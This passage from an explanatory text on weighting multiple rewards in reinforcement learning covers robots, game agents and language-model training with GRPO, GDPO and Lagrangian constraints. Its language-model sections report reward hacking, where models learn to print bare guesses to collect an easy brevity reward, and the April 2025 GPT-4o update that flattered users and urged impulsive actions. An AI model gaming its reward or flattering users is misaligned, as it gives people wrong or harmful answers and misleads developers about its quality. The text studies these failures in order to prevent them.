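The researchers varied all three weights together, so the inequality above doesn't apply to every pair of settings. But with all the weight on corpses, the best policy would collect at least as much corpse reward as a policy for any other setting, so a strong negative correlation is suspicious. Common summary scores didn't reveal the problem. In Snake and the battle game, an ordinary agent that couldn't receive weights had a higher hypervolume than the weight-conditioned agent.

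With three or more weights, an ordinary graph shows only a small part of the possible settings. A parallel coordinates plot shows all the weights at once. Each weight has its own vertical axis, and each setting is a line that crosses every axis at the value of that weight. A designer can highlight the settings that produced a certain behaviour. If their lines bunch together on the first axis but spread out on the second, that behaviour seems to need a particular value of the first weight but not of the second. Relationships are easy to see only between neighbouring axes, and the lines don't show what the agent did.

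### Interactive Reward Tuning

*Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines parallel coordinates with a map of behaviours and video. The system first trains a weight-conditioned policy. It then draws many sets of weights, runs the policy with each and places the resulting behaviours on the map. The user explores the map and narrows the range of weights, and the system can draw a new sample from that range. Once the user settles on one set, the system trains the policy further on those weights alone.

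To make the map, the system needs a measure of how similar two runs are. Comparing them step by step can be misleading if one robot does the same thing slightly later than another. Suppose two robots' speeds over six steps are

A: 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0

B: 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0

The step-by-step differences add up to 6, although both robots speed up and slow down in the same way. Dynamic time warping can match one step in a run with several in the other, as long as the steps stay in order. It finds the matching with the smallest total difference. Here it matches A's first two zeros with B's first zero and A's last zero with B's last two, so the distance is 0. This groups similar movements together, but it can hide a delay that matters, such as a car braking one step too late.

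The system then turns these distances into a flat map using t-SNE, an algorithm designed to keep similar runs close together. Nearby points usually represent similar runs, but the size of a cluster and the distance between clusters may mean little.

The user works with two linked views. The Embedding View shows the map. When the user selects a group of points, parallel coordinates show the weights that produced them. The Sample View plays videos from the group and plots the robots' observations, actions and rewards over time. If the runs form a narrow band on these charts, the videos probably represent the whole group well. The charts can also help with quantities that are hard to judge by eye, as the BIRD researchers found with contact force and speed, provided that the simulator records them.

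Shi and colleagues demonstrate the system by teaching a simulated two-legged robot to do the splits. The reward has four terms, for the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. The map shows two clusters. In the larger one, most of the weight is on straight legs and a straight torso, and the robot keeps its body rigid and falls down. In the other, the thigh angle and closeness to the ground have more weight, and the robot attempts the splits.

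Many of these attempts fail because the robot tips over or bends its legs. A robot lying on the ground scores well for being close to it, although it loses points for its tilted torso. The user keeps only the runs that end with the torso off the ground and both legs straight. After watching the few that remain, the user chooses weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which make the robot do the splits.

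The researchers tested their approach only in simulation, with no human users. They placed 200 random points on a flat map and chose one as the target, the behaviour the simulated user wanted. With their method, the simulated user repeatedly chose the better of two clusters until one point was left. In the main baseline, pairwise comparison, the user chose the better of two individual points, which is the usual question in preference learning. Utility was 1 minus the normalised distance between the chosen point and the target.

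| Simulated user | Interactive tuning after 15 queries | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judges values with random noise | 0.954 | 0.929 |
| More likely to choose an option the better it is | 0.972 | 0.904 |

The simulation assumes that behaviours close together on the map are nearly equally good. On a real map, the best behaviour might be in a cluster of poor ones, and a user who rejected the cluster would never see it. Judging the average quality of a group of behaviours also probably takes a person longer than comparing two clips, so the same number of queries may not take the same amount of work. Shi and colleagues accept that users without experience of visual analysis would need training, which could cancel out the time saved.

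### Finding the movements behind a trade-off

A map groups whole runs, but one run can contain several kinds of movement. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, try to measure how each kind contributes to the trade-off at a given set of weights. Their method has five steps:

1. Record the trained agent over 25 runs.
2. Cut the runs into overlapping segments of 20 time steps and summarise each with a neural network.
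3. Group similar segments into clusters.
4. Train one new policy on all the recorded data, and others on the same data with one cluster left out.
5. Compare their returns.

They applied it to a simulated two-legged runner with equal weights on speed and saving energy. Leaving out one cluster, which the videos showed to be small, slow hops, raised the return for speed by 34% and lowered the return for saving energy by 15%. Leaving out a cluster of longer, faster strides lowered the return for speed by 29% and raised the return for saving energy by 11%. A designer who wants a different balance can see which movements the new balance would encourage.

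The method explains a copy of the agent trained on recordings. At equal weights, the copy trained on all the recordings had a speed return about 10% below the original agent's, so smaller effects would be hard to trust. When speed had three times as much weight as energy, removing any one of the six clusters changed neither return by more than 5%, so the method explained little. It also requires training a new policy for every cluster, which is some of the retraining that a weight-conditioned policy avoids.

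If both returns drop, the missing cluster may have helped with both objectives, or the new policy may have had too little data. Rajapakse and colleagues saw both returns drop for a four-legged robot whose objectives were distance along two axes. The videos showed that the missing cluster contained fast diagonal movement, which helps with both objectives.

### People who set the weights themselves

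In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) gave people direct control over an AI partner in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two chefs make and deliver soup. The partner always received a reward of 1 for each dish the team delivered. During training, it also received randomly weighted rewards for putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering dishes itself. Participants could later set each of these weights to 1 to encourage the behaviour, −1 to discourage it or 0 to leave it neutral.

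In a first experiment, 59 participants compared this partner, its settings hidden and all at neutral, with one that had trained by playing with copies of itself. Teams with the weight-conditioned partner delivered more dishes in four of the five kitchen layouts, and participants usually preferred it there. Training on varied weights may have prepared it for the different ways people play. It had no advantage in the fifth layout, where the AI partner does all the jobs that the weights affect, so varying the weights in training added little variety to the behaviour of the chef it worked with.

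In the second experiment, 116 participants played with three versions of the weight-conditioned partner. They could adjust the first version before each round, using one control for onions and another for plating and delivery. The other two had fixed settings, which participants could see only in the second version. In each of two layouts, participants played three rounds with each version and then chose one for a final round.

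Allowing for score, layout and settings, participants rated the adjustable partner as more predictable, effective and enjoyable than the one with hidden settings. The difference in perceived effectiveness was 1.55 points on a 21-point scale, slightly more than the effect of delivering one extra dish. Participants also rated the adjustable partner as more effective and enjoyable, but no more predictable, than the one whose fixed settings they could see. In every layout, they were most likely to choose the adjustable partner for the final round.

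Participants also gave higher ratings to partners that seemed to follow their settings, and the effect was stronger when participants had chosen the settings themselves. A weight-conditioned agent that doesn't respond to some of its weights, as in Snake, may therefore be especially frustrating to use.

In three layouts, participants tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though other combinations scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that participants wanted a more predictable partner. Participants may also have wanted to divide the work clearly, or may not have learned in three rounds which combinations scored best. Showing them the expected score for each combination could help separate these explanations, because anyone who still chose a lower-scoring one would be doing so knowingly.

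## Weighting several rewards when training a language model

Developers of language models also add up weighted rewards. A new model first learns to predict text, and developers then typically use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. The model is the policy, the prompt and the text so far are the state, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward usually arrives once, for the finished answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals reflect questions such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. A typical sum might be

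r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × brevity + w₃ × format + w₄ × helpfulness + w₅ × safety

A short program can check the length and format of an answer, and often its accuracy too. Helpfulness and safety usually need a score from another trained model. Some developers take safety out of the weighted sum of rewards and train the model under a constraint on safety instead.

The weights are also exchange rates between rewards in language model training. But this training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model and a step that rescales the rewards, and both change the effect of the weights.

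### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

The starting model already writes fluent text, and training on rewards can damage this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, explains that unrestrained training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

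KL = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and grows as π assigns more probability to answers that were unlikely under π₀. Training maximises the expected reward minus β × KL, where the coefficient β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

For a single prompt, this problem has an exact solution. *EXACT* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. This makes ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] equal to r(y)/β plus a constant, so

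π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and to work on control and reinforcement learning from 2005 to 2010.

Suppose the delivery robot starts by choosing each of its three behaviours with equal probability, and β = 1. At w = 1.5, Fast and Careful each score 4 and Moderate scores 3. Fast's probability is then e⁴/(e⁴ + e³ + e⁴), or 42%.

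| w | Fast | Moderate | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 51% | 15% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 1.6 | 34% | 15% | 51% |

The probabilities change gradually instead of jumping at w = 1.5, as they do with the plain weighted sum. The randomness bonus in CAPQL has the same effect, because a KL penalty with a uniform starting policy differs from such a bonus only by a constant. Moderate is still never the most likely choice.

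The smoothing depends on β. At β = 0.1, Fast's probability falls from 98% at w = 1.4 to 2% at w = 1.6, which is nearly as sharp as the old jump. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that when β is small, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. Small values are common. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, uses 0.001 or 0.0005. With β = 0.001, the exact solution multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 22,000 if its reward is just 0.01 higher. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty opposes the pull towards a single outcome but doesn't remove it, so developers have to tune it carefully.

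Unlike in a plain weighted sum, the overall size of the weights now matters, because doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. The same weights can also produce different behaviour in two models with different starting policies. If the robot initially chooses Fast 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, Fast and Careful become equally likely at w = 2.22 instead of 1.5.

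A finite penalty on an answer cannot rule it out. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the solution gives some probability to every option the starting policy might choose. With β = 1, taking 5 points off an unsafe answer's reward makes it about 150 times less likely relative to the alternatives, but a model that answers millions of prompts may still produce it.

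### Rescaling rewards within a group of answers

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), introduced in 2024, is a popular algorithm for this kind of training. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO adds up the weighted rewards for each answer and compares its total with the rest of the group:

advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *CorrGRPO* (2026) writes out the standard objective, in which the KL penalty is a separate term. Doubling every weight therefore has no effect in GRPO, because the standard deviation it divides by doubles as well. This division also makes the exact solution only a rough guide to what GRPO will produce.

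Liu and colleagues show that this step can give an answer that earns two rewards the same advantage as one that earns only one. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 for accuracy and 1 for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same.

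The alternative, GDPO, rescales each reward separately and then adds the results. The answer that earns both rewards now gets 0.707 for each, or 1.414 in total, while the answer that earns only one still gets 0.707. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps these proportions.

The same change also preserves the effect of the weights. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and the model gives two wrong answers, one of which is short. Their totals are 0.1 and 0, so GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of 0.707, the same as if brevity had a weight of 0.9. GDPO multiplies by the weight after rescaling, which makes the advantage 0.0707 before the final step. However, if one answer is correct but long and the other is wrong but short, both methods give each answer an advantage of zero when the weights are equal.

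Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, where a model must call outside software in a fixed format. Over five training runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO had an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and 80.7% of its answers were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates totals of 1 and 2, but the models trained that way never learned the format.

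### When an easy reward takes over

Liu and colleagues then tested whether weights could make a model prioritize accuracy over brevity. A correct answer to a math problem earned a reward of 1, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned a second reward. The length limit was much easier to learn. With equal weights, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy temporarily fell.

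Using a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, they kept the weight on accuracy at 1 and lowered the weight on length. They also tried a conditioned reward, which gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. The table gives the GDPO results on problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. Before this training, the model got 55.4% right and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time.

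| Weight on length | Correct, ordinary length reward | Over the limit | Correct, conditioned length reward | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary reward, the model obeyed the length limit almost all the time even at a weight of 0.25, and accuracy stayed below its starting level. With the conditioned reward, accuracy rose above that level at every weight, but far more answers were too long. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of one or two points mean little by themselves. But average accuracy across five sets of problems was also higher with the conditioned reward at every weight (70.4% to 71.2%, compared with 68.6% to 69.3%). Under GRPO, conditioning made no difference to this average when the two weights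 were equal, but raised it at the lower weights.

An easy reward has an advantage because it is nearly certain. Suppose a model can either guess in a few words, which always earns the brevity reward but is never right, or reason at length, which earns no brevity reward but gives the right answer with probability p. Guessing scores an amount equal to the brevity weight, and reasoning scores an average of p times the accuracy weight. With equal weights, guessing scores higher whenever p is below 1. With weights of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on brevity, guessing still scores higher on problems where p is below 1/9. A model that has settled on guessing also gets little practice at reasoning, so p may never rise.

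In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified model with three actions. If the reward treats two objectives equally and one is easier to achieve, GRPO's average update leads to the easier behaviour from any starting point. They also trained Qwen3-4B on difficult mathematics problems, with a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens.

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
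|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 |
| Accuracy only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights on accuracy and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 on accuracy, 0.1 on brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With either weighted sum, the model learned to print a bare guess, even though a better model would have scored higher. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the guessing model scores at most 0.9 × 0.213 + 0.1, or about 0.29 per answer. The model trained with the conditioned reward gave answers that were both correct and short 33.2% of the time, so it would score at least 0.33 on the same weighted sum. Li and colleagues attribute the guessing to GRPO's rescaling, which gives short answers a large advantage on hard prompts where every answer is wrong, however small the weight on brevity.

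A method close to GDPO, which rescales each reward separately, still collapsed at equal weights, solving 21.7% of the problems. Li and colleagues did not test separate rescaling with a lower weight on brevity, a combination that might have done better.

Another test included a deliberately faulty reward for negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems had negative answers. With the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, almost all answers ended up negative at every weight tested from 0.1 to 0.5. With Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 did no visible harm. A weight tuned on a small model to save money may therefore produce a different result on a large one.

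A conditioned reward can still fit into a weighted sum. If accuracy and brevity are each 0 or 1, the total is

r = accuracy + w × accuracy × brevity

By changing a term, the designer removes the reward for a short wrong answer, which no positive weight could do. But the designer must know which objective comes first. If a safety reward counted only when an answer was helpful, a model would earn nothing for safely declining a dangerous request. When the order is unclear, Li and colleagues propose training briefly on each reward alone and giving priority to the one that moves the model least from its starting point, on the theory that exploiting a reward usually requires unusual answers. This method picked accuracy in all their tests, but they accept that a reward that causes little drift could still be the wrong one to put first.

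Weights sometimes matter less than this. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on rare diseases and learns from six rewards, each between 0 and 1, for qualities such as evidence support and coverage of the patient's details. Four sets of weights gave average scores between 70.65 and 71.68, while removing one reward lowered the average to 69.83. Several of these rewards probably improve together, unlike brevity and accuracy, so the model faces fewer trade-offs.

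### Equal weights on unequal scores

For tasks without a single right answer, developers often use a rubric, a list of written criteria that a judge model applies to each answer. They then add up the judge's scores, though some developers have the judge weigh the criteria itself. Even with equal weights, some criteria may have more influence than others.

Suppose a judge gives answers that mention a price 20 points more, on average, than answers that don't, but gives friendly answers only 5 points more than unfriendly ones. With a weight of 1 on each criterion, mentioning the price adds four times as much reward as being friendly. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this reward gain imbalance. The criterion's effective coefficient is

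weight × (average score when met − average score when not met)

The judge model Mistral-7B had an average gap of about 22 points on PointRubric, a data set whose labels show which criteria each answer actually meets. The standard deviation across criteria was about 9 points.

Dividing each criterion's scores by its gap, the obvious remedy, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it. They used the true labels, which developers wouldn't normally have. The original scores put all the answers to a prompt in the right order 75.30% of the time, compared with 70.26% for the equalised scores. On a second data set, the figure fell from 14.87% to 12.39%.

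Dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge's scores for both criteria are typically off by 3 points, the error after division is 0.15 of a criterion for the price but 0.6 for friendliness. A small gap may mean that the judge can hardly tell whether an answer meets the criterion, in which case the original imbalance usefully gave that criterion less influence. The imbalance can also do harm, by letting one criterion that the judge scores confidently outweigh several others.

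Fan and colleagues therefore limit extreme scores without equalising the gaps. For each prompt, their method splits the scores into a low and a high cluster and finds the median of each. It raises scores below the low median to the low median, and lowers scores above the high median to the high median. This increased the share of fully correct rankings from 75.30% to 77.22%. Using a better judge, Qwen3.6-27B, helped more, giving 84.89% with its original scores. Limiting the scores had a larger effect in training. On a writing test scored out of 100, a model averaged 43.3 before training, 45.8 after GRPO training on the original scores, and 52.2 after GRPO training on the limited scores.

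Fan and colleagues also tried the importance weights that came with the data set. Compared with equal weights, these made the rankings less accurate in four of ten comparisons and more accurate in four. This is weak evidence about whether the importance weights are good, because the better answer in this test is the one that meets more criteria, regardless of how important they are.

### Changing the weights during training

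If a model learns to be brief in the first hundred steps, keeping the same weight on brevity may waste effort or reduce accuracy, so several recent methods adjust the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases these adjustments on each reward's gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would increase that reward fastest. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the other rewards' gradients.

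They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the lost weight moved to accuracy. With GRPO, the model averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per answer. Three sets of fixed weights gave about the same accuracy but needed 831 to 861 tokens. On two other models, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and the method helped little.

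He, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *SAW* that computing a separate gradient for each reward made each training step take 159% to 189% longer. Their own method adds less than 3%, because it uses only the rewards the model has already earned. It weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward that is about the same for every answer gets little weight. On tool calling, this raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points over the same algorithms with equal weights. In these runs, the model learned to make correct calls well before it learned the format, so developers can't assume that format is always easier to learn.

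Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, lower a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum:

current weight = original weight × (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range, and γ controls how quickly the weight falls (it is not the discount factor). With equal original weights and γ = 0.75, accuracy at s = 0.4 counts more than six times as much as brevity at s = 0.95.

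They compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, again with rewards for accuracy and length.

| Method | Average accuracy on four tests | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 42.6% | 487 |
| He and colleagues' method | 47.4% | 855 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 49.9% | 856 |

Fixed weights made the model much less accurate than before training. The two adaptive methods in the table avoided most or all of this loss and still cut the length by more than half. The gap between them is uncertain, since each result comes from only two or three training runs with standard deviations of about two points. Two other adaptive methods reached only about 40% accuracy, worse than GDPO with fixed weights.

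These methods still require the designer to choose a trade-off. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, raising γ from 0.75 to 1 slightly increased accuracy and reduced the length reward, much as changing a weight might. The formula also counts any unearned reward as room for improvement, even if the model can't earn it. And if the weights change according to how fast the model learns, their final values no longer reflect how much each objective matters to the designer. Developers can limit this by adapting only some of the weights. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a model to suggest edits to images, uses five rewards and adapts only the weights on length and diversity.

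### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change to the mix of rewards may have helped make GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI released the updated model on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

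OpenAI published an explanation on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy". It believed they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new reward had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

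A new reward can weaken an old one even if nobody lowers the old one's weight. If an algorithm rescales the total, as GRPO does, adding a third reward of equal weight to two others reduces each one's nominal share from a half to a third. It is unclear whether this happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no weights and reported no experiment that removed only the new reward, so its account doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed or whether a smaller weight would have been enough.

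Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong. The measures OpenAI uses in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had earned a high reward in training by winning approval could do well in the trial for the same reason.

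## Replacing fixed weights with limits, rankings or non-linear scores

A designer often knows how much of a problem is acceptable but not what weight to give it. The delivery robot's designer may want at most 2 bumps an hour without knowing how many delivered parcels should offset one bump. With fixed weights, the designer has to guess a weight, train the robot, count the bumps and guess again. Constrained methods let the designer set the limit directly, and an algorithm finds the weight.

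### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

The environment and reward of an ordinary reinforcement-learning task together form a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. If G(π) is the expected return of policy π and C(π) is its expected cost, the problem with a single limit d is to

maximise G(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

For the robot, G is parcels per hour, C is bumps per hour and d is 2. A policy is feasible if it respects every limit, and the best policy is the feasible one with the highest return. In an ordinary decision process, at least one of the best policies is always deterministic. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is not guaranteed with constraints, so the agent may have to choose partly at random.

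Most methods combine the reward and the limit into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = G(π) − λ[C(π) − d]

Here λ (lambda) is the Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ lowers L without bound. If the policy respects the limit, the lowest value of L is G(π), at λ = 0. The policy with the highest minimum over λ is therefore the best policy that respects the limit.

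The method works because the two steps can swap places. With λ fixed, λd is a constant, so maximising L means maximising G − λC, a weighted sum that any standard algorithm can handle. The remaining task is to find the λ that makes this maximum as low as possible. L falls as λ rises when C is above d, and falls as λ drops when C is below d, which gives the update

new λ = max(0, λ + η[C(π) − d])

where η (eta) is the step size. With several limits, each has its own multiplier and its own update.

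For the robot, the highest value of L at a given λ is the largest of 10 − 2λ (Fast), 6 (Moderate) and 4 + 2λ (Careful). This maximum is lowest at λ = 1.5, where it equals 7. A half-and-half mix of Fast and Careful delivers 7 parcels with 2 bumps, but Moderate, the best single behaviour within the limit, delivers only 6. The swap therefore gives the right answer only if the robot may mix behaviours. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 proof that the two orders agree in general when stochastic policies are available.

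### The method on the delivery robot

Suppose η is 0.2 and λ starts at 0. In each round, the robot learns the best behaviour for the current λ and works for an hour. The algorithm then updates λ. Careful always scores 4.

| Round | λ | Fast's score, 10 − 4λ | Behaviour | Bumps | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | Fast | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 8.4 | Fast | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6.8 | Fast | 4 | 1.2 |
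| 4 | 1.2 | 5.2 | Fast | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.6 | Careful | 0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 5.2 | Fast | 4 | 1.6 |

From here on, λ alternates between 1.2 and 1.6, and the robot alternates between Fast and Careful. It averages 7 parcels and 2 bumps an hour.

So a constraint is still a weight, but the algorithm sets it. The designer doesn't have to work out that Fast and Careful tie at a weight of 1.5. If the engineer replaces the bump counter with the sensor that records five contact steps per bump, the designer only has to change the limit from 2 to 10. The weight at the tie is also the number of parcels gained by allowing one more bump, since raising the limit from 2 bumps to 3 would allow 8.5 parcels instead of 7.

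But no single policy from this process both meets the limit and delivers as many parcels as the limit allows. If training stops after round 6 and the designer keeps the latest policy, the robot has 4 bumps an hour, twice the limit. If it stops after round 5, the robot delivers 4 parcels when it could average 7. A smaller step size brings λ closer to 1.5, but the policy keeps switching because no weighted sum selects anything between the two behaviours.

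Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same thing with an agent that patrols a centre and two outer regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and otherwise be in the centre as much as possible. It can stay in an outer region but not in the centre. If both regions' multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the centre whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy never leaves that region. If both are exactly 1, all policies score the same. Choosing at random between the two available moves would satisfy the requirements exactly, but no multipliers make that the only best policy.

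Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to update the multipliers after training. They train a weight-conditioned policy with the multipliers as its weights. As the agent works, the multipliers change according to how well it has kept to each limit, and this switches its behaviour. For the robot, the excess is the number of bumps so far minus the 2 allowed per hour, and λ is 0.2 times that excess, so it reflects past violations. The excess never goes above 8, so after 100 hours the average is at most 2.08 bumps an hour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the long-run averages meet the limits with probability one. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met every requirement.

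### A comparison in a video-game setting

Roy and colleagues compared fixed weights with constraints on tasks typical of non-player characters in games. In the smaller of their two simulated worlds, the Arena, an agent had to reach a goal. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

The first experiments used fixed penalties, with seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Testing every combination took 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three. When the only requirement concerned the marker, every weight produced an agent that met it, and many of these agents also navigated well. With the lava requirement added, two of the 49 runs produced an agent that met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs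 succeeded. The agent ignored the requirements when the weights were low and was distracted from the goal when they were high.

Roy and colleagues' constrained method uses indicator costs, which are 1 at any time step where the agent shows a given behavior and 0 otherwise. The average cost is therefore the share of time steps with that behavior, so "in lava at most 1% of the time" becomes a limit of 0.01. With other costs, a sensible limit can be hard to guess, and they describe earlier researchers who first trained an unconstrained agent to find out what range the costs fell in.

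The basic method could handle each requirement alone. With all five at once (the original three, plus limits on speed and on time off the ground), it produced an agent that respected the limits but did not reach the goal. The agent had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could not improve without breaking a limit along the way. Two changes to the method addressed this and a related problem.

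Multiplier normalisation keeps the weights from growing without bound by requiring those on the main reward and all the constraints to add up to 1. One constraint can still dominate, but it can't make the updates arbitrarily large. In one test, researchers imposed an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. Training stayed stable with normalised multipliers, but with ordinary ones the weight kept climbing, training became unstable and performance collapsed.

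While several constraints are broken, normalisation gives them nearly all the weight and leaves little for the task. Roy and colleagues therefore add success as a constraint, requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of runs. They also use a "bootstrap constraint", in which the multiplier for success sets a minimum weight on the main reward, which includes small rewards for getting closer to the goal. If the agent keeps failing, this minimum rises and strengthens the incentive to reach the goal. With the success constraint, the agent met all five limits and reached the goal, and the bootstrap version learned much faster. The method also worked with four limits in a far larger world with buildings, uneven ground and jump-pads, although this took up to 50 million steps.

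Each of the 343 fixed-weight runs lasted 3 million steps, while each run with five limits lasted 10 million, so some of the fixed-weight agents might have improved with more training. A finer grid might also have found a good setting. Still, the grid search used about a billion steps in total without meeting three requirements, whereas the constrained method met those three and two more in about a hundredth as many steps. The basic Lagrangian method also failed at the task, so the success depended on the researchers' additions.

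*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further and replaces the entire reward with constraints on what the robot must do, using the multipliers to balance them. The designer then has to specify how much is enough for every part of the task, even where more would always be better.

### The case against fixed penalties

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that fixed weights are usually the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. One of their reasons is that there may be no weight that gives the wanted result, as with Moderate. Another is that finding the weight that produces a given level takes repeated training, because a weight sets a trade-off rather than the level itself. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and a systematic search for the penalty weight took seven training runs.

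Ramirez and colleagues also compared how sensitive the two approaches are to the number the designer picks. A classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of 70%. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, 15 reached the target. At the target, the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the nearest penalty that met the requirement. They concede that a finer search would probably find a penalty that works. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effort of tuning, and doesn't show that fixed weights can't do this task.

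The remaining argument for limits is that they make a company easier to hold accountable. If a company promises that its robot will have at most 2 bumps an hour, anyone can check the claim, and raising the limit to 3 is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty from 1.6 to 1.4 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. This argument would hold even if the right weight were easy to find. A team could publish a target alongside its weights, but nothing in the training would push the agent towards that target.

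Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no natural threshold. A designer who always prefers fewer bumps and has no particular number in mind gains little by inventing a limit. Their criticism also does not cover the classical penalty method, which penalizes only the excess over a limit. If the penalty in points is twice the square of the number of bumps above 2 in an hour, Fast scores 10 − 8 = 2, Careful scores 4 and Moderate wins with 6.

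### Limits that are impossible, unstable or met only on average

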